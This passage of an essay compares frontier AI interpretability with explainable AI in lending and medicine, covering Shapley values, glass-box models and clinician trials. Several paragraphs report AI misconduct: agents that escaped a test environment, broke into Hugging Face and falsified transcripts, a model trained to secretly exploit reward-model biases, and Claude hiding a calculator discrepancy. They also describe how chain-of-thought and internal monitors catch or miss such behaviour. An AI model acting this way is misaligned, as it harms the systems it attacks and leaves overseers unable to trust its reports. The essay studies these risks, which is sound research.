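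Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while turning activations into readable text was more manageable.

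Lindsey's other reasons have more to do with what Anthropic needs. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their answers and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey expects this to become less informative because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and the model's own account may not be enough to establish that.

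These reasons have no close parallel in credit or medicine. A lender can observe all of a credit model's inputs and outputs, and an explanation comments on what the lender can already see. Anthropic expects the text its models produce to leave out more and more of the reasoning that matters. If so, findings about internal activity will give developers information they cannot easily get elsewhere, and will therefore be more likely to change a decision.

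### Monitors in use

Both companies now run internal monitors on models that the public uses. Anthropic's monitors, which are based on its tools for translating activations into text, are meant to catch misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so Anthropic has to rely mainly on other safeguards. With 2027 weeks away, the company is still well short of the goal in Amodei's essay.

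Google's monitors are probes, used mainly to detect misuse by people. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that its experiments informed the probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. The experiments focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes performed badly when inputs were much longer than those used in training, and the researchers had to change both the design of the probes and the range of training examples. Because probes take very little compute to run, the best arrangement paired them with a language model that reads the text.

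People have to work out what a heat map or an adverse action notice means for them, which is one of the main difficulties with both. A monitor avoids this because software can block an answer or refer a conversation to a reviewer as soon as the monitor's score passes a threshold. But a probe that only flags cyberattacks explains hardly anything. Its success shows that a model's internal activity contains useful signals, but it is much weaker evidence that laboratories need to understand how their models work.

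An unreliable monitor can still be worth running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports an argument by Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, that interpretability adds value as one layer of defence if it has some signal and its errors differ from those of the other layers. Suppose a monitor reading a model's written reasoning misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and an internal monitor misses 40 percent. If their errors are unrelated, only 4 percent of dangerous actions get past both. If the internal monitor misses everything the first one misses, adding it catches nothing more. An internal monitor's standalone accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions it will change.

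Internal methods appear to have played no part in the investigation of one serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, but METR could not query the main model involved. Henry, who builds probes, found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own report.

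OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong gives the pessimists some support. The company says its existing monitor, which reads written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running at the time. If so, a simpler method than interpretability would have been enough. But METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. A monitor that reads the model's internals would not have depended on the agents' written account, although nobody has shown that one would have caught this attack.

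### Whether the laboratories have conceded the argument

Sceptics can reasonably see the two changes of direction as a concession, because both teams have moved some way towards Hendrycks and Hiscott, who had already advised against neuron-by-neuron reverse-engineering. Nanda and colleagues write that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, though they do not rule it out or want all such work to stop.

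Defenders of frontier interpretability argue that partial understanding has been enough to act on. They cite Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers weakened the model's awareness of being tested without knowing in detail how that awareness worked. Anthropic's discovery of the training data behind Claude's stray Russian replies is a similar case. Medicine has many precedents. For example, doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

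This is a good answer for finding faults. An incomplete picture can show that something is wrong and suggest where to look, and the researchers can then confirm it by other means. The answer is much weaker if a laboratory wants to know that a model has no serious faults, because the dangerous part may be one the researchers have not understood. Kästner and Crook wanted holistic explanations largely because they hoped to anticipate failures on inputs nobody had tried. By settling for less, the laboratories give up, at least for now, most of the hope of certifying that a model is safe.

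Some researchers think the laboratories are giving up too early. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in 2026 that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most people assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire studied models that send each token through only some of their parts. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in those parts increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons also seemed to have a single role. Henry notes that Goodfire itself calls its audits preliminary, and that its one published graph of a trillion-parameter model covers a hand-picked part. If the results hold up, researchers may again hope for full understanding, but even if they knew what each neuron does, they would still have to work out how millions of them act together.

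### Dead salmon and false discoveries

A different objection applies even to partial findings. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time, deliberately without correcting for the number of comparisons. They found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes. If there are 50,000 and chance alone produces a false match in one of every thousand, about 50 will match by accident.

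*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Guided backpropagation failed the same test in 2018. The finding about causal analyses undermines any claim that frontier interpretability is safe from the older field's errors simply because its researchers intervene on the network. Changing part of a random network also changes its output, and with enough parts to choose from, a researcher may well find some whose effects fit an appealing explanation.

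Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and to test it against specific alternatives. They also stress identifiability, or whether the available evidence could single out one explanation. If two accounts of a network predict the same results in every experiment, repeating those experiments will not show which is right.

Some frontier findings withstand this objection better than others. The account of Claude's stray Russian replies led researchers to faulty training data that existed outside the network, and in a planted-fault test the investigators' answer is either right or wrong. The couplet experiment has a more modest safeguard, which is that the words that appeared were the ones the researchers had written into the text, and a random push would be unlikely to produce them. Claims about what a model suspects are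 harder to check because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested two predictions. If their autoencoders detect evaluation awareness, their output should indicate it more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make a test more realistic. Both predictions held. This is reasonable evidence that the autoencoders measure something real, but it cannot establish that any one report of a suspicion is correct.

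People who hold the optimistic view should expect most of the five differences to favour frontier models. Greater size should be less of an obstacle than it appears, because developers can act on partial findings and more of the reasoning in the most capable models is hidden. Who decides should matter most, because researchers can take a finding straight to colleagues who can repair the data or retrain the model. Adversarial pressure should make internal monitors more valuable as written reasoning becomes less trustworthy, provided models do not learn to defeat both internal monitors and those that read written reasoning. The lack of a legal duty should matter little as long as incidents keep giving laboratories their own reasons to investigate. Internal findings should help most with the kinds of fault that ordinary testing misses, and they should change how developers repair a model more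 often than they persuade anyone that it is safe to release.

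## Model size and what there is to explain

People who expect little from frontier interpretability think the size of the models will make its findings less reliable, while people who expect more think developers can act on findings that cover only part of a model. Both groups treat credit models as the easy case. A person can work out a complete feature attribution by hand for a model with three inputs, but this soon gets harder as inputs are added.

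### Dividing up a credit score

Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default from their debt, late payments and income. Without any of these facts, it predicts 10 percent, the average for all applicants. With all three, it predicts 30 percent for one applicant. An explanation has to divide the rise of 20 percentage points among the three inputs, which requires the model's prediction for every combination of them.

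| Inputs the model has | Predicted default |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Debt | 18% |
| Late payments | 20% |
| Income | 9% |
| Debt and late payments | 34% |
| Debt and income | 16% |
| Late payments and income | 18% |
| All three | 30% |

Adding debt alone raises the prediction by 8 points, from 10 to 18 percent. If the lender has already added late payments, debt raises it by 14 points, from 20 to 34 percent. The effect of an input therefore depends on which inputs the lender added before it. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order, and three inputs can be added in six orders.

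| Order of adding the inputs | Debt | Late payments | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, late payments, income | +8 | +16 | −4 |
| Debt, income, late payments | +8 | +14 | −2 |
| Late payments, debt, income | +14 | +10 | −4 |
| Late payments, income, debt | +12 | +10 | −2 |
| Income, debt, late payments | +7 | +14 | −1 |
| Income, late payments, debt | +12 | +9 | −1 |
| Average | +10.17 | +12.17 | −2.33 |

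The three averages add up to 20. Late payments did most to raise the predicted risk, and income lowered it slightly. A general formula gives the share of any input *i* without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the prediction from a set of inputs *S*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in that set, and *M* is the total number of inputs. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With three inputs, it is one third when *S* is empty or contains both of the others, and one sixth when *S* contains one of them. For debt, the formula gives:

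φ(debt) = ⅓(18 − 10) + ⅙(34 − 20) + ⅙(16 − 9) + ⅓(30 − 18) = 10.17

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed this way of explaining predictions and called it SHAP. The paper showed that SHAP's shares are the only ones that add up to the prediction, give no share to a missing input, and never reduce an input's share when the model changes to rely on it more.

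Three inputs require eight predictions, one for each combination of inputs. A fourth input doubles the number to 16, because each of the eight combinations can occur with or without it. Thirty inputs require more than a billion. The larger models in FinRegLab's lending experiments had 652 inputs, and the number of possible combinations has 197 digits.

Many credit models avoid this problem because they consist of decision trees. A tree ten questions deep uses at most ten inputs to score one applicant. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents an algorithm that goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of the input combinations of each size would reach each endpoint. The model's output is the sum of its trees, so the shares from separate trees can be added together. For *T* trees with up to *e* endpoints and a depth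 of *d*, and a model with *M* inputs, the work falls from about *T* × *e* × 2ᴹ steps to about *T* × *e* × *d*². With 100 inputs and trees ten questions deep, 2ᴹ is roughly 10³⁰, while *d*² is 100. The researchers' program could explain a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

The shortcut does not work for every model, and a model's form can matter as much as its size. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact values are intractable for several common kinds of neural network, even in the simplest version of the method, and for groups of trees that decide by majority vote. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for logistic regression, a standard credit model. A lender can avoid this problem by explaining the log odds instead of the probability, since the log odds are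 a sum of the inputs' effects.

### A model the lender can replace

Tabular models have two advantages that matter more than fast computation. Their inputs, such as late payments, already have names that the lender, the regulator and the applicant understand. And a lender that cannot explain an opaque model can often replace it with a glass-box model that is about as accurate.

One such model, the explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate function for each input and for a limited number of pairs:

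*F*(*x*) = *f*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

A person can plot every term in this model and read off what it contributes to a prediction. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with nine others at identifying which of 442,067 people in a US health survey had already had a heart attack. The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

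| Model | All 39 inputs | Without two inputs that give away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.841 |
| Explainable boosting machine (glass-box) | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.893 | 0.844 |
| Neural network | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 0.893 | 0.844 |

The two inputs were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest CT scan, both of which often follow a heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's performance by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst of the ten. The choice of inputs therefore mattered far more than the choice of model. The glass-box model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

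People who find a fault in a glass-box model can fix it directly, as doctors did with a well-known model of pneumonia risk. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' study, a model with a single cut-off detected 75 percent of women's past heart attacks and 89 percent of men's. The model's terms showed that sex affected its predictions mainly in combination with age, general health and smoking. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the average gap from about 13 points to one. But setting separate cut-offs for women and men, which doesn't require looking inside the model, worked about equally well.

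The evidence from lending is less one-sided. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points on the same score, put on a 100-point scale. But explainable boosting machines are trained in a similar way to boosted trees, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes these machines as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost, a leading boosted-tree program.

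Tabular foundation models pose a newer challenge. They are already trained on many tables and use a lender's past loans as worked examples. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. Two of these opaque models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, did best on average, with the largest gains where there were few loans or few defaults. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models also lose accuracy when the outcome depends on complicated combinations of inputs. A lender with plenty of ordinary loan records will often lose very little accuracy by using a glass-box model, but one launching a new product may lose more.

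A lender that needed to understand its model could choose one simple enough to understand, and some lenders avoided machine learning for that reason. Explanation methods in credit and medicine may therefore have been used mostly where understanding mattered less, which would be one reason they changed so few decisions. An AI laboratory that needs to understand its best model has no simpler model that works as well.

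### Why small models were not easy either

Feature attribution can mislead even when a model has only one input. Suppose a model predicts default from income alone. One applicant's predicted risk is 12 percent and the average is 10 percent, so the attribution to income must be +2 percentage points. The applicant wants to know whether earning more would reduce the predicted risk. That depends on whether the model's predicted risk rises or falls with income near the applicant's current income, but the attribution is +2 points in either case.

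*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem extends to much richer models. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. Shapley values have both properties, as does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

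Take any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, such as risk that falls with income and risk that rises with it. If the class of models is flexible enough, it contains models of both kinds with exactly the same attribution. The reason is that the share also depends on predictions for other people, who may be very different from the applicant. Changing the model for those people can give income any share at all without affecting how the model behaves near the applicant. Any test that uses only the attribution must therefore satisfy:

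specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising one kind of behaviour, and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising the other. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which is the best possible trade-off.

The theorem is about the worst case and does not apply to linear models. To test what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard tabular and image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted whether raising an input would raise the output about as accurately as random guessing. On simple tabular data, some cruder methods did better, including LIME and the plain gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in an input. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

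These results are compatible with the more encouraging tests in lending, where changing the inputs with the largest positive Shapley values reversed far more refusals than changing random ones. Real credit models may have regularities that the theorem does not assume, such as risk that rises steadily with the number of late payments. But a lender has to check for them. The easiest way is to change the income figure and run the model again, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing over a more elaborate attribution.

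A more detailed attribution can be accurate but not very useful. In a talk that Jessica Hullman described on a statistics blog, the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg discussed extended Shapley values, which include the joint effects of pairs, triples and larger groups of inputs. These values describe a model exactly if they include groups as large as the largest combination the model uses. With 652 inputs, though, there are 212,226 pairs and about 46 million triples, so an exact description is useful mainly for models simple enough to understand without it.

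Size was therefore only one of the older methods' problems. A Shapley value mixes a model's behaviour near one applicant with its behaviour everywhere else, which is a problem in small models too. A method that answers a narrower question and tests the answer by changing something could be more reliable on a large model than Shapley values are on a small one.

### What a frontier model lacks

Anyone can read the text that goes into a language model, but the steps that turn it into an answer have no names. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse-engineering into three stages: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. In credit, the columns of the file largely provide the parts. In a language model, the obvious parts are single neurons and attention heads, the components that move information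 from one token to another. Both are poor candidates because they respond to several unrelated things.

The right parts may also be unlike anything a person would look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to do addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only after studying the trained network.

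Frontier models also lack a short computation that a person can follow. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain need to see a heart specialist the same day. Its rule gives 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and 0.5 for being over 65. It subtracts 1 point if the pain has a clear cause outside the heart, and patients with at least 2 points go to the specialist. One patient has 1.5 points until the troponin result comes back high, which raises the total to 2.5. Any member of staff can see what changed and what would reverse the decision.

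The clinic then adds a chat assistant. A doctor asks whether a normal troponin result alone would change the assistant's recommendation, and it answers that this depends on the overall picture. The answer sounds reasonable, but the staff have no fixed rule to check it against.

A model made of 1,000 decision trees, each up to ten comparisons deep, computes a score with at most 10,000 comparisons and a sum. A language model with 70 billion parameters does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

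### How much current methods recover

Natural language autoencoders come with a figure for how much of an activation they capture. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the average squared error of the rebuilt activation with the average squared distance between activations and their mean:

variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) ÷ (distance from the mean)

A method that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1. The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on written summaries and eventually reached 0.6 to 0.8.

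This does not mean that they explain 60 to 80 percent of the model's reasoning. The missing part could be unimportant detail or information an investigator needs. A higher score also does not guarantee more informative text. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for two smaller Claude models, but its text did best on four of five tests for information the researchers expected to find.

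The invented details are a bigger problem for anyone relying on a single sentence. When a model read a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's text named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the passages, and more training did not reduce it. Broad claims and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes.

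The researchers also consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens, because the autoencoder generates around 500 tokens of text about each activation. A 10,000-token transcript would already produce about five million tokens of text. Each autoencoder covers only one layer. In the planted-fault test on Claude Haiku 3.5, descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer included individual odd habits but not the motive behind them.

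Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps between activations. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how strongly features inside the model affected one another and one particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it on Claude Opus 4.6 as it solved a sum with a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The graph supported this because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the question and influenced the answer more than the calculator's result did.

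Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Agents are even harder to explain because they act over many steps and their situation keeps changing. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines a web-browsing agent. In 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions on live websites, the agent tried to use buttons or search boxes that did not exist.

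A probe could partly predict the mistake before the agent had written anything, scoring 0.80, where guessing scores 0.5. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85 percent of the mistakes and spoiled 7 percent of the valid actions. If those rates held for the whole set, steering would correct about 570 actions and spoil about 100.

Explaining the mistakes was much harder. Adjusting the parts of the network that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9 percent of them. Researchers often locate a cause by comparing two runs that differ in one respect, but here a single different action also changed the page and the history. The steering direction also lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions.

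Aghzal and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, and allowed at most ten actions per task. Their results suggest that a developer can sometimes prevent a fault without understanding its cause, but that the fix may stop working after a minor change. Understanding a fault's cause and making a fix last are both harder with frontier agents that work for hours.

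### Language models built to be interpretable

A laboratory could also copy the lender's solution and build a language model that is easier to interpret from the start. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys five ways of doing this. Some designs add up simple functions, as glass-box models do for tabular data. Others tie internal variables to named concepts, keep different kinds of information in separate parts of the representation, or divide the work among specialised modules. The fifth approach is to train the network so that only a few of its parts are active at once.

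All of these restrict the model, which can reduce its performance. If all information has to pass through a list of named concepts, the model loses whatever the list leaves out. Newer designs often add a side channel for the remaining information, which improves performance but also lets the model use information that nobody has named.

The most ambitious recent attempt is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs and describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). To train it on about 1.35 trillion tokens, they first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that labels text with them. Just before producing its output, the model adds up contributions from these concepts, so a user can see exactly how much each one counted and strengthen or suppress it. The user can also trace an output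 back to the input text and to similar training data.

Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the gap is not a clean measure of how much interpretability reduces performance. In separate experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained versions with and without the concept layer across a 1,000-fold range of computing power. The concept layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale, and the larger models were easier to interpret on the team's own measures. The extra parts make up 4 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model, and the team expects them to make up less than 1 percent of a frontier model.

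This is direct evidence against the idea that larger models must be harder to understand, but it covers only part of the model. The exact breakdown starts from concepts the network has already computed, and most of the network's computation happens before that point. No one has shown that the approach's drawbacks remain small at the frontier. A bank can fit an explainable boosting machine to the data it already has, whereas a laboratory would have to train a new frontier model from scratch and hope it was as capable as the old one.

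### The compression argument

The most general objection based on size comes from Hendrycks and Hiscott's AI Frontiers essay. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes. If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, they argue, the model could probably be much smaller. They compare this with human judgement, noting that drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it, because many small influences contributed to the choice.

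Tabular data supports part of this reasoning. If the pattern in a set of loans has a short, accurate description, a lender can use it as the model, which is more or less what a glass-box model is. If language had an equally short description, nobody would need a frontier model. The impossibility theorem also supports this reasoning, since it shows that two models with opposite behaviour can share one summary.

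But the argument only rules out short descriptions of everything a model does. A decision may depend on a single fact, which can be short to state even when the model is very large. Knowing that a long book is in Russian is enough to decide which translator to hire, though not to rewrite the book. Mismatched training data caused Claude's stray Russian replies, and a developer could act on that fact without knowing how Claude processes Russian.

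This reply does not help a laboratory that wants to certify a model as safe. The laboratory needs to know whether the model would do anything dangerous in any situation it might face, and no single fact can settle that.

AI agents can also get around the limits of human memory, because they can read far more than a person can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the planted-fault test to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had trained the target model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and had then taught it to secretly exploit 47 of them. Using only a natural language autoencoder and conversation with the target, the agent sometimes discovered that the target knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

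Agents that could search only the earliest training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with access to all the data tended to assume that the fault came from later training and looked there first. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped agents connect an odd habit they had already noticed to its underlying cause, and did little to increase the number of odd habits they found.

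Automated reading therefore weakens the compression argument but doesn't remove it. An agent can search through millions of tokens of explanation, but the people deciding still receive a short report and have to judge whether the agent looked in the right places. This is easiest when the report leads to something they can inspect, such as a faulty set of training examples.

### Which way size moves the prediction

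For release decisions, the size of frontier models is a good reason to expect interpretability to change even less than explainable AI did in credit and medicine, because current methods miss much of what happens inside these models. Size matters much less for development decisions, because one correct clue may be enough to repair a model, AI agents can help find it, and the laboratory cannot simply switch to an equally capable glass-box model. On balance, size is a reason to predict slightly less change, but the credit and medical record is still not an upper limit.

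Repeating a planted-fault test at several model sizes could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would hide the same faults in a small, a medium and a frontier model, then give investigators the same budget with and without access to the internals. Some of the faults should appear only in agent runs far longer than 10,000 tokens. If internal access helped about as much in the largest model as in the smallest, size would be a weak reason for pessimism. If the benefit shrank towards zero as the models grew, Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument would apply to repairs as well as to safety guarantees. The existing results for three Claude models do not show which is true, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave each autoencoder a different training budget and caution against using the results to compare model sizes.

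## Who reads the explanation and who makes the decision

The effect an explanation can have depends on the reader's role as well as on the size of the model. In credit and medicine, four kinds of people read explanations. A refused applicant can correct an error in a credit file, pay down a debt or try another lender, but cannot change the model. A clinician decides about one patient at a time and usually cannot retrain the program that marked the X-ray. A bank's independent validator can block a model before the bank uses it, which affects every later applicant. An engineer can remove an input, repair the training data or build a different model.

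Most of the disappointing evidence comes from clinicians, partly because they are the easiest of the four groups to study. Researchers can give two groups of doctors the same cases, show the explanations to only one group and count the correct diagnoses. Getting a bank to validate the same model twice, once with explanations and once without, is much harder. The best-measured part of the credit and medical record is therefore about people who can do little when they learn that a model is unreliable, except disregard its advice about the patient in front of them.

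### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulatory guidance has recommended explanations to limit the harm from a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

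The clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

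| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The difference between the two columns is the effect of the explanations, which few studies isolate. With the biased model, the explanations recovered 2.3 points of lost accuracy (calculated before rounding), with a 95 percent confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without any AI.

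A heat map is poorly suited to this task because a biased model can draw the wrong conclusion from the relevant part of the image. The participants were also mostly generalists, who may have been less able than radiologists to notice a misplaced highlight. They judged written cases and could not examine a patient or order another test.

### When explanations help clinicians

Explanations also made no clear difference in a much larger set of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23).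 Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence did not significantly change either result.

Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. In the same setup with fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, people who lacked this judgement have generally not gained it from explanations.

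This is weaker evidence about explanations than the biased-model experiment, because studies that showed explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways. The results also varied widely, and the participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to check whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others.

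Some later trials are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. The explanations named features that dermatologists look for and showed where they were in each image. Balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, was 79.9 percent with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7 percent with explanations, a gain of about half an image in 16. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists always saw the explanations in a second round with the same images, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again.

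*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three each saw one kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

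But GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 percent of cases compared with 75 percent. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, radiologists' accuracy did not differ significantly between the reasoning (94.0 percent) and the plain diagnosis (89.6 percent). The reasoning also didn't help radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong, they accepted the diagnosis about 30 percent of the time with either the reasoning or the plain diagnosis. With the list of five, they accepted GPT-4's wrong first choice 80 percent of the time.

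Reviews of the medical literature also report mixed results. Of 13 studies of performance covered by *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites one of the better results for heat maps, in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with the maps than with the AI's output alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations that used similar past cases or named medical concepts helped with decisions in several of these studies, whereas feature attribution more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system.

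### Changing a decision without improving it

Explanations can strongly affect clinicians without improving their accuracy much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, a supporting citation was associated with a rise in acceptance of the advice from 34 to 77 percent. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, a citation was associated with a drop in resistance to the advice from 92 to 35 percent.

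Whether such a shift helps depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Consider 100 disagreements in which either the physician or the model is right, and let *p* be the share in which it is the model. Citations add 43 correct answers for every 100 cases in which the model is right and remove 57 for every 100 in which it is wrong:

change in correct answers = 43*p* − 57(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 57

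If the model is right in 75 of the disagreements, citations lead to 18 more correct answers. If it is right in only 25, they lead to 32 fewer. The break-even point is 57. A citation therefore works much like a general increase in trust, which improves decisions when the model is good and worsens them when it is bad.

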